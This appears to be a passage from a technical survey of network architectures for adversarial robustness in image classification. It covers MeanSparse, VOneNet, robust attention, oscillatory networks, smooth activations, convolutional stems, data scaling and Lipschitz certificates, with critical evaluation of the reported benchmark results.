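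Xie, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch between the two collections in their appendix and add an experiment with CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. CLIP had to pick the right caption for each picture from a batch of 32. It succeeded on 73.74% of clean pictures and on 21.16% under attack at a budget of only 1/255. The attack works on that task too, but CLIP is not one of the robust ImageNet networks, so the experiment can't show why those networks' scores fell.

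The drop from 59% to 19% is good evidence that robust networks give unstable answers on pictures unlike their training data, but weak evidence that ImageNet scores overstate robustness on new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. A fair test of the second claim would need new photographs with ImageNet labels. About 10,000 would be plenty, because the 95% margin of error at 50% robust accuracy would be only about one percentage point.

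## Later components that suppress noise inside the network

Since 2019, researchers have proposed other components meant to remove an attacker's changes from the feature maps before those changes grow, as Xie and colleagues intended their denoising blocks to do. These use thresholds, random noise, modified attention or coupled oscillators instead of smoothing. Researchers have reported large gains for several of them, but have tested few on ImageNet against an attack designed for that component.

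### MeanSparse

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds an operator at the activation functions of an adversarially trained network, without changing the network's weights. The operator removes small deviations from a channel's average.

The method first runs training images through the network and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. A number α, which the designer chooses, sets how much to erase. The operator then turns each activation a into

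a′ = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a′ = a otherwise.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.50, and α is 0.2. The threshold is 0.10, so every activation between 0.30 and 0.50 becomes 0.40. The table shows what happens when an attacker raises three activations by 0.04 each.

| Clean activation | Output | Attacked activation | Output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
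| 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

MeanSparse replaces activations close to the mean with the mean itself. This erases changes within that range, can enlarge changes that cross its edge, and passes on changes outside it. Amini and colleagues argue that erasing variation near the mean barely affects the network's accuracy on clean images but greatly weakens adversarial perturbations. Unlike a denoising block, MeanSparse processes each activation without comparing it to those at other positions, and it needs no further training.

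On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues added it to a robust Swin-L, a large vision transformer. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.56% to 62.12%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 78.92% to 78.86%.

A score of 62% is only meaningful when compared with a score on the same images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists 62.3% under AutoAttack for a robust Swin-L from RobustBench without MeanSparse. That test used a random sample of 1,000 images, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way.

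### An attack adapted to the threshold

The operator's output is constant inside the band around the mean, so its derivative there is zero. In the example, an attacker gets no gradient through the activation at 0.47, although raising it by 0.04 would change the output by 0.11. Rounding pixel values hides gradients in the same way.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their operator masks gradients. They tested the operator with Square Attack, which needs no gradients, and with a version of PGD adapted to it. Both tests used only a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a far smaller network than the networks that achieved their record scores.

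RobustBench now lists a stronger test on three of the larger networks. It combines both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gets around the threshold's useless derivative. This attack accounts for the difference between the 75.28% in Bunzel's ranking and the 73.10% in RobustBench's. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table has the same comparison for a third network.

| Data and network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, Auto-PGD and BPDA |
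|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains become losses of 0.6, 2.1 and 0.4 points. The comparison is fair to MeanSparse, because the networks without it have no threshold to work around and AutoAttack had already run Auto-PGD on them with usable gradients. With 10,000 test images, the two smaller losses could be due to chance. The loss of 2.1 points is more than three standard errors, even treating the two scores as independent, so MeanSparse probably made that network easier to fool. This may be because an attacker can exploit the jump at the edge of the band once the gradient points towards it.

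The ImageNet result has had no such test. RobustBench's highest ImageNet score is 59.68%, so the leaderboard does not include the 62.12% result. BPDA lowered the three CIFAR scores by 2.2 to 3.1 points. A similar drop would leave the Swin-L with 59.0% to 59.9%, about where it was before Amini and colleagues added the operator. This is a rough guess because the images, the budget and the type of network all differ. RobustBench does not list who ran the BPDA attacks, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has tested MeanSparse with an adaptive attack.

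A gentler threshold may avoid part of the problem. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) describes layers that use soft thresholding, which shrinks every value by a fixed amount λ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that:

T(x) = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ, 0).

With a threshold of λ = 0.10, a value of 0.09 becomes 0 and a value of 0.11 becomes 0.01. The output therefore doesn't jump at the threshold, whereas MeanSparse would keep a deviation of 0.11 in full. The designers attacked their network with BPDA, using the identity function on the backward pass, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

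They also estimated gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring the output, and found that these estimates agreed with the computed gradients at every depth. This is much weaker evidence than the BPDA result, because MeanSparse would pass the same check almost everywhere, as the true derivative inside its band is zero. However, the BPDA result comes from the designers themselves.

### VOneNet: a fixed model of the visual cortex

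Four years before MeanSparse, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layers of a standard network with a model of V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* calls the result a VOneNet.

The model works in three steps:

- A bank of Gabor filters, each a small striped pattern, measures how strongly every part of the image contains edges of a particular orientation and width. The designers took the range of filters from recordings of neurons in monkeys, and training never changes them.
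- Half the channels imitate "simple" cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The others imitate "complex" cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two responses are g₁ and g₂, the output is proportional to √(g₁² + g₂²), so it stays nearly the same when an edge shifts slightly.
- Random noise is added to each response r, with a variance equal to r, because the firing of real neurons varies in roughly this way. A response of 4 gets noise with a standard deviation of 2, and a response of 100 gets noise with a standard deviation of 10.

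The rest of the network trains on unattacked ImageNet images with the noise present from the start. The noise hides an attacker's small perturbations among larger random changes rather than removing them, and it trains the later layers not to depend on fine detail.

Dapello and colleagues attacked the networks with untargeted 64-step PGD, using EOT to account for the random front end. They limited either the change to each colour value, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the sum of all changes. They tested two strengths of each limit and averaged the results.

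| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| With the V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training, no front end | 62.4% | 52.3% |

The front end produced one of the more striking results for a purely architectural change. It raised accuracy under attack by 34.7 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 points. Its accuracy under attack came within about a point of adversarial training's, and its clean accuracy was much higher.

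But the budgets were tiny, with the two limits on changes to each colour value set at 1/255 and a quarter of that. Even an undefended ResNet-50 kept 16.4% accuracy on average, although such a network scores 0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The adversarially trained network was trained against changes of up to 4/255, so it was tested well inside that range, where its advantage over other methods is smallest. These results give no evidence that a VOneNet would keep half its accuracy at the usual ImageNet budget.

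PGD with averaged gradients is the strongest attack Dapello and colleagues used. RobustBench does not accept networks with random outputs, so it has no independent VOneNet score to compare with their results.

### Attention designs for vision transformers

Self-attention in a vision transformer takes weighted averages over image patches, much as a non-local denoising block does over positions. An attacker who changes the attention weights can make a patch draw on the wrong parts of the image, so some designers have tried to make these weights harder to change.

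Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) did this in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, which introduced a family of networks called RVT. Ordinary attention computes

softmax( QKᵀ / √d ) V,

where the entries of QKᵀ measure how well each pair of patches matches, d is the number of channels and V holds the features to be averaged. RVT multiplies each match by a learned weight for that pair of positions before the softmax. If the weight for a pair is close to zero, its score stays close to zero whatever the patches contain, so an attacker gains little by making them look alike.

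The largest version of RVT kept 29.9% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD, compared with 21.3% for DeiT-B, an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. Without the new attention and a new form of data augmentation, it scored 27.4%, so most of the gain came from other changes, such as how the network divides up the image. The two additions together account for the remaining 2.5 points, and the attention alone may have contributed less.

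The attack used only five steps and a budget of 1/255. Adversarial training without a special attention mechanism protects far better, even at four times that budget. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports 49.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, a standard transformer about the same size as DeiT-B. That model has lower clean accuracy than RVT, at 74.7% against 82.7%.

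*Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2023) takes a more statistical approach. It treats attention as an estimate made from all the patches and replaces it with estimators that, like a median, give less weight to outliers. The method resembles feature denoising, and it scored a few points higher than a small DeiT on ImageNet. The gradient attacks again had a budget of 1/255. Neither design appears in RobustBench's ImageNet table, so the evidence for both is limited to weak attacks run by their designers.

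### Networks that settle into a stable state

Another group of designs lets the features evolve over several steps towards a stable state. The aim is for a clean image and its adversarial version to end up in nearly the same state. One design adds a neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network with such a block at 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network it was built from scores 66.56%, so the block seems to add almost 5 percentage points.

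The block had masked the network's gradients, so the gain disappeared when the tester ran Auto-PGD on the original network and used the resulting images to attack the network with the block. Together with AutoAttack, these images cut its accuracy to 64.20%, 2.4 points below the original network's.

The newest design of this kind is oscillatory predictive learning, from September 2026. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained this way, without adversarial examples, reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is higher than any adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

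The network's basic unit is an oscillator, a vector of length 1 that can turn but can't grow or shrink. In the main version it has two dimensions, so it behaves like the hand of a clock. At each step, every oscillator x turns a little of its own accord and is also pulled by the input and by neighbouring oscillators. If v is the total pull, only the part at right angles to x has any effect:

v − (v·x) x.

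The network updates each oscillator x by adding the oscillator's own rotation and the part of the pull at right angles to x, both multiplied by a step size, and then scaling the result back to length 1. For example, suppose x is (1, 0), the pull is (0.5, 0.8) and the step size is 1. The part of the pull at right angles to x is (0, 0.8). Leaving out the oscillator's own rotation, the sum is (1, 0.8), which scales to (0.78, 0.62). The oscillator has turned 39 degrees towards the pull, which points at 58 degrees. If an attacker disturbs a few oscillators, the others can pull them back into line. The main version has three layers and takes three of these steps in each.

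The "predictive" part is a training stage without labels. The network receives differently altered copies of an image, such as crops, and learns to predict its features for one copy from its features for another. The network is then trained with labels in the usual way. Habibi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
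| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive training | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators only | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators with predictive training | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Predictive training had no effect on a ResNet-50 but added 11.7 points to the oscillatory network's score. The full method scored 50.44% on CIFAR-100, and there are no ImageNet results. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, 358 times fewer than for the leading adversarially trained network.

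The scores come from AutoAttack's version for randomized networks, because the oscillators start in random positions. This version averages each gradient over 20 draws and leaves out FAB, Square Attack and, more importantly, targeted Auto-PGD, the most reliable attack in the full suite.

Habibi and colleagues ran further checks to rule out gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily with more steps, from 79.80% after 10 to 76.10% after 100. Accuracy under Square Attack, a black-box attack, was 81.81%. They interpret its being weaker than the white-box attacks as a sign that the gradients are useful to an attacker.

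Habibi and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, using PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 to make images that they then tested on the oscillatory network. Its accuracy fell to 70.59%. The attack used no information about the oscillators, yet it lowered accuracy 6 points more than the white-box suite did, which is a classic sign of masked gradients. Under the same attack, the network without predictive training scored 67.05%, so the gain from that training shrinks from 11.7 points to 3.5. The 70.59% is therefore a better upper bound on robust accuracy than the headline figure. Counting the images on which either attack succeeded would probably lower it further, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may do so too.

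The robustness also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Replacing two-dimensional oscillators with four-dimensional ones raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that oscillators confined to a circle are too tightly coupled for an attacker to move them independently, while extra dimensions give the perturbation more freedom. It is equally possible that both versions are easy to fool and that the attack gets usable gradients only from the four-dimensional one. Testing the two-dimensional network on adversarial examples made against the four-dimensional one would help to decide between these explanations, because similar networks tend to share more weaknesses than an oscillatory network and a ResNet-50 do.

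In their longer table of trial runs, two runs with the same listed settings reached 75.85% and 30.13% robust accuracy. Five runs of the main configuration varied by less than one percentage point, so either the table omits a setting that matters or training sometimes gives very different results under the same settings.

In the same table, a version whose oscillators always start in the same positions scored 76.81%, so the random start contributes little to the result. This version has no randomness, so researchers outside the group could run the full AutoAttack suite on it, including the targeted attacks, as a simple next test.

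## What architecture adds when training is held equal

Without adversarial training, choosing one standard architecture over another gives no protection at the usual ImageNet budget. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on two ordinarily trained networks of similar size: ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and DeiT-S, a vision transformer. At a budget of about a quarter of a unit on the 0 to 255 scale, the transformer kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet 17.8%. At the usual budget of 4 units (4/255), both fell to 0%.

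Comparisons of architectures depend on adversarial training, which differs from paper to paper. New architectures are usually trained for more epochs, from a better starting point or with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops, colour shifts and blends of two pictures). *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists three versions of the same transformer, ViT-B, that differ in their adversarial training and reach 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5% AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255. A new design compared only with the weakest of these could appear 10 points better even if the design itself contributed nothing.

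### Two ways to equalise training

*RobustART* (2021) compares architectures on ImageNet under the same training settings, which is fair only if the settings suit them all. In *Robust Principles* (2023), Peng, Xu and colleagues trained 21 standard networks with one fast recipe. Under 10-step PGD at 4/255, a ResNet-50 scored 30.4%, while ConvNeXt-T, a more modern CNN of about the same size, scored 10.5%. That low score mostly reflects the training recipe, because Singh and colleagues got 48.6% from a ConvNeXt-T with a recipe that suited it, even though they tested it with AutoAttack, a harder test.

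The alternative is to give each architecture a recipe that works for it and match only the size, the training attack and the number of epochs. Bai and colleagues did this after several failures. With its usual strong augmentation, DeiT-S collapsed to about 4% accuracy under 5-step PGD, but it reached about 44% once they phased the augmentation in over the first ten epochs. With the ResNet's recipe, DeiT-S trained stably but lost 8.4 points under 100-step PGD, and the ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). The weakness of this approach is that one architecture may have had more tuning than the other.

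Changing one component inside an otherwise fixed network avoids most of these problems, as the null-block control did for feature denoising.

### Smooth activation functions

The usual activation function, ReLU, passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In 2020, Cihang Xie, who had led the feature denoising work, and a group mostly at Google tried smoother replacements. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, began with parametric softplus:

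f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + e^(αx)), with slope 1 / (1 + e^(−αx)).

With α = 10, the curve of parametric softplus looks much like ReLU's. But as the input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, its slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525, while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1.

Adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to build the adversarial example and once to update the weights. To save computation, Xie and colleagues built each example in a single step of the full 4/255 budget. With ReLU, a unit just below zero contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the step is about to switch it on, so the gradient leaves out part of the step's effect. With softplus, that unit has a slope of almost a half, so the gradient includes it and the attack can find a harder example for the network to learn from.

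When a one-step attack on ReLU networks used the gradient of softplus in place of ReLU's, accuracy fell from 16.9% to 12.9% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 48.7% to 48.0% on an adversarially trained one.

They then separated the two uses of the gradient. In the first four rows below, the network always computes its output with ReLU, and only the gradients used in training change. Robust accuracy is that of a ResNet-50 under 200-step PGD at 4/255.

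| Where the smooth function replaces ReLU | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Gradients for the training attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both sets of gradients | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| Everywhere, softplus | about the same | 38.7% |
| Everywhere, SiLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Using better gradients during training raised robust accuracy by 3.9 points, even though the finished network was still an ordinary ReLU network. This is more than two thirds of the 5.7 points gained by switching to softplus. Much of softplus's benefit therefore comes from making adversarial training work better. Better gradients helped more in the weight updates than in the attack. Extra computation didn't produce a similar gain, since a second attack step added only 0.6 points and doubling the number of epochs lowered robust accuracy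 by 1.8 points.

SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so unlike ReLU it also responds to negative inputs. To test whether this explained the gain, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, which is smooth only at α = 1 because its slope is α just below zero and 1 just above it. Raising α to 2 cut robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. With a version that stays smooth at every α, the drop was at most 0.5 points. These results are strong evidence that smoothness itself matters.

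The gain also holds under AutoAttack. When Bai and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU, the smooth activation function common in transformers, a ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack rose from 26.4% to 35.5% on the full validation set. This 9.1-point gain was slightly larger than the gain under 100-step PGD, whereas one would expect it to be smaller if GELU were masking gradients.

On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues found that Softplus raised a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU raised it by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU.

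In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) propose that robustness depends on how sharply the activation function bends. They measure this by its largest second derivative, which is α/4 for parametric softplus and α/2 for a SiLU with x replaced by αx inside the exponential. In their experiments, robustness peaked when this value was between 4 and 10, across several training methods and two network sizes. They argue that a gentler bend leaves the network too close to linear, while a sharper one makes the loss more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which other researchers have linked to worse robustness on new images.

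All of these experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with one training run per setting. The range of 4 to 10 does not fit the earlier ImageNet results. Standard SiLU has a maximum second derivative of 0.5, which is further from that range than the 2.5 of the softplus above, yet SiLU was 3.6 points more robust. This does not refute the theory, because the two functions also differ in shape, but it is a good reason not to assume that the same range is best on ImageNet.

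### Convolutional stems

A network's stem is its first few layers, which shrink the image before the main blocks process it. Transformers usually have a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares and turns each into a list of features in a single step. The squares are 16 pixels wide in a standard ViT and 4 in a ConvNeXt. A convolutional stem instead applies a series of layers with small overlapping filters, and each layer halves the image's height and width. Singh and colleagues replaced the patch stem with four such layers in a ViT and two in a ConvNeXt, which barely changed the number of weights.

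They repeated the comparison as they improved the training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 on RobustBench's 5,000 images, and each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch stem | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S, patch stem | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
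| Start from an ordinarily trained network | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Better training added between 11.5 and 13.7 points. The stem added 2.6 to 5.2 points to the ViT and at most 1 point to the ConvNeXt. Sampling error could explain any one of the ConvNeXt differences, although all four are in the same direction.

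The top row is the fairest test of the stem. There were no ordinarily trained networks with the new stems, so Singh and colleagues added the stems to existing networks and trained the resulting networks on clean images for another 100 epochs. Some of the ViT's larger gains in the lower rows may come from that extra training.

The stem mattered more against attacks that the training had not included. In the top row, it raised the ConvNeXt's accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2 (with colour values scaled from 0 to 1). Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

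Convolutional stems may work partly because their filters overlap. Peng and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a stem of 4-pixel patches and moved the patches closer together so that they overlapped. Accuracy under 10-step PGD rose from 31.7% with no overlap to 33.2% with the most. Even without overlap, the patch stem beat the standard ResNet-50 stem, which scored 30.6%, so a patch stem isn't always worse.

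### Depth, width and block design

A designer with a fixed number of weights can spend them on more blocks or on wider ones. Peng and colleagues compare the two by dividing the number of channels in each group of blocks by the number of blocks, then averaging over all groups except the last. For a ResNet-50, this gives

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32.

They adversarially trained many randomly chosen designs on ImageNet and found that the most robust ones had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Deep, narrow networks did better than shallow, wide ones. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has a ratio of

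(36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13) / 3 ≈ 9.

They then made three more changes to it. They used a convolutional stem that shrinks the image later and has more channels. They also added squeeze-and-excitation, which averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to weight the channels, and replaced ReLU with SiLU. Every version had about 26 million weights and the same fast training. The table shows accuracy under 10-step PGD at 4/255 on the full validation set.

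| Version | Robust accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.59% | |
| Deeper and narrower | 33.87% | 3.28 points |
| New stem | 34.90% | 1.03 points |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.43% | 1.53 points |
| SiLU | 39.65% | 3.22 points |

Peng and colleagues trained each version three times, and the standard deviation was at most about half a point, so chance can't explain the total gain of 9.1 points. The gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Delayed shrinking added 2.5 points as the only change to a ResNet-50, and a wider stem added 1.5. Together, in a network that was already deeper and narrower, they added only 1.0. SiLU is the exception, adding 3.5 points alone and 3.2 as the last step.

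Some architectural changes that improve accuracy on clean images can lower robust accuracy. ConvNeXt has one activation function per block instead of three, which raises its clean accuracy. The same change in a ResNet-50 lowered average robust accuracy from 30.4% to 24.8%.

With longer adversarial training, the redesign raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 from 34.96% to 44.14% for a ResNet-50 and from 39.78% to 46.26% for a ResNet-101. A larger network gained 6.9 points even though its redesigned version had 18% fewer weights. These are some of the largest gains from architecture on ImageNet, but networks with the same number of weights can require different amounts of computation. Singh and colleagues list RobArch-S, a closely related design by the same group as the redesign, at 6.3 billion operations per image, compared with 4.1 billion for a ResNet-50, so part of the improvement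 may come from extra computation.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

Self-attention added no measurable robustness when Bai and colleagues adversarially trained a transformer and a CNN with the same activation function. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S scored 35.50% and a ResNet-50 with GELU scored 35.51%. A ResNet-50 with ReLU scored 26.41%, which is consistent with early comparisons that suggested transformers were more robust than CNNs.

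Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, reached a different conclusion using ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. They report that adversarial training works much better on transformers, and that the best of them, Swin, exceeds 60% at 4/255. They attribute Swin's result to its use of both self-attention and feature maps that shrink in stages, which they think helps the network use features of the whole image.

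The robust networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik and colleagues, show why such a result is hard to interpret. The paper lists four of them with AutoAttack scores at 4/255 on the same 1,000 randomly chosen images.

| Network | Type | Weights | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 million | shorter, older optimiser | 71.0% | 42.2% |
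| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 86.6 million | 300 epochs, strong augmentation | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 million | 300 epochs, strong augmentation | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 196.5 million | 300 epochs, strong augmentation | 79.7% | 62.3% |

These scores don't isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks also differ in size and training. Swin-L has more than four times as many weights as the ResNet-101, which also had shorter training and weaker augmentation. The ViT-B has fewer than half as many weights as either of the two top-scoring networks, and ViT-B networks from other groups have scored from 43.0% to 53.5%. Replacing the ResNet-101 with its redesigned version would close some of the gap. Only ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are similar in both size and training, and their scores differ by 2.2 points, about one standard error if the two scores are treated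 as independent.

A comparison of two smaller models on more images gives much the same result. Singh and colleagues attacked a CNN (ConvNeXt-B) and a transformer (Swin-B) from concurrent work, each with about 88 million weights and 300 epochs of adversarial training. The CNN scored 55.8% and the transformer 56.2%. Attention is evidently not necessary for high robustness, and most of the large gap between transformers and CNNs in older comparisons arose because the CNNs were ResNets.

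In tests by Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-T led ViT-S by 4.6 points when both used patch stems, but by only 1.4 when both used convolutional stems. Most of the lead therefore came from the stem, the layers that first process the image, rather than from the choice between convolution and attention in the main blocks.

Architecture appears to matter even less against black-box attackers. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tried 13 such attacks on ImageNet at 4/255 and found that neither architecture nor model size made much difference within each family of defences. But there was little left to improve, since one strong attack that fooled an ordinary network on 87.4% of images fooled an adversarially trained model from 2020 on only 2.2%.

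### More data and larger networks

Increasing a network's size improves its robustness. With ReLU, Xie and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4% by replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-152, which is three times as deep. Changing only the ResNet-50's activation function raised it more, to 42.3%, with no extra computation. The two gains partly add up, since a ResNet-152 with SiLU reached 46.0%. Their largest network, EfficientNet-L1, scored 58.6% under 200-step PGD, but they did not test it with AutoAttack.

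The effect of data is clearest on CIFAR-10, where researchers use generative models to make extra training images. Peng and colleagues trained a large network, WideResNet-70-16, in its standard form and in a version redesigned according to their principles. Both versions were tested with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training images | Standard design | Redesigned | Gain from the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
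| CIFAR-10 only | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 points |
| With 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 points |
| With 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 points |

The standard network's accuracy rose by 20.5 points when generated images were added to its training data, although other changes to the training account for some of that gain. Redesigning the network added much less, and the benefit shrank as the amount of training data grew. With the most data, the gain was small enough to be chance.

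Making a network bigger wastes computation if the amount of training data doesn't match its size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) uses trends from smaller training runs to predict the best combination of network size and data for a given amount of computation. A network with 79 million weights, chosen this way, reached 71.59% on CIFAR-10 and beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million. A larger network trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71%.

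ImageNet researchers have used far less extra data. Bunzel found that 29 of the 30 ImageNet models on RobustBench used none. Extra images may also help little if used only for ordinary pretraining. Singh and colleagues found no further benefit from starting with a network trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images, instead of one trained on the usual 1.28 million.

Adversarial training has worked far better with a much larger dataset. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Zeyu Wang and colleagues trained ViT-g, a very large but otherwise standard transformer, on DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion web images. They report beating the previous ImageNet record under AutoAttack at 4/255 by 11.4 points, which puts the network's accuracy at about 71%. This appears to be the highest published score, and it was achieved without any special component for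 robustness.

The leaderboard does not reflect that result. In Bunzel's July 2026 count, its newest ImageNet model dates from 2024, and its top score, MeanSparse's 62.12%, is about 9 points lower. Differences of about a point near the top may not come from the network. Singh and colleagues raised a ConvNeXt-B from 56.1% to 57.3% just by testing it on images 256 pixels wide instead of 224, although larger images also give the attacker more colour values to change.

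### What robustness costs

In Bunzel's comparison, models lost an average of 8.5 points of clean accuracy relative to ordinary networks, but the worst ImageNet model lost 20.5 points and one scored 0.4 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. These figures probably understate the loss for some models, because many of the ordinary networks' scores come from training recipes that later ones have improved on.

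Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images less in larger networks. Using matching training recipes, Xie and colleagues measured a drop of 7.1 points for a ResNet-50 with SiLU (from 76.8% to 69.7%) but only 1.9 points for EfficientNet-L1 (from 84.1% to 82.2%).

Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs doesn't fully measure what a network loses through adversarial training. In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested an ordinary ConvNeXt-L and an adversarially trained one on unaltered pictures from other collections. The adversarially trained network was less accurate on photographs chosen because they had fooled a ResNet-50 (14.1% against 41.3%) and on everyday objects seen from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds (17.7% against 27.1%). It was more accurate on art and cartoons (59.4% against 53.5%) and on sketches. Adversarial training seems to make networks rely more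 on shape, which helps when texture is missing or misleading, but not with every unfamiliar picture.

Robustness to one kind of attack also carries over only partly to others. The most robust ConvNeXt-B by Singh and colleagues scored 56.3% at 4/255, the kind of change it was trained on. It scored 49.4% against changes with a Euclidean length of up to 2, and 23.6% against changes that summed to at most 75, which is enough to turn 75 colour values from 0 to 255. A ViT-B with a convolutional stem scored slightly lower at 4/255 (54.7%) but higher on the other two tests (56.3% and 32.1%). Which of these architectures is more robust therefore depends on the threat model.

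Robust networks can also disagree with people about what a picture shows. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks tested agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

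The near-50% figures are weaker evidence against the networks than they seem. The two networks always chose opposite labels, so each person had to agree with exactly one of them, and the average across the four networks had to be 50%. The figures do show that no network agreed with people clearly more often than the others.

Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give better evidence. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This disagreement does not contradict the networks' robustness scores, because the pictures lie far outside the small region around each photograph that adversarial training protects. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link across the 17 networks between a network's agreement with people and its number of weights, clean accuracy or accuracy under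 PGD.

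## Architectures that come with a proof

Every robust accuracy reported so far was measured with a particular attack, so a stronger attack could lower it. For some networks, a short calculation can instead prove, for each image, that no change smaller than a certain distance will alter the network's answer, whatever the attack. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that this proof, called a certificate, shows only that the answer is stable, and the answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose certificate covers the chosen radius.

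Exact methods can check the robustness of ordinary networks too, but they are far too slow for large ones. Designers avoid this problem by building networks whose robustness is easy to prove.

### The Lipschitz certificate

Write F(x) for the list of logits the network computes for image x. The network is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of images x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ now means Euclidean length. The smallest L for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. If L is 1, moving the image by a distance of 0.1 moves the logits by at most 0.1. Colour values here run from 0 to 1.

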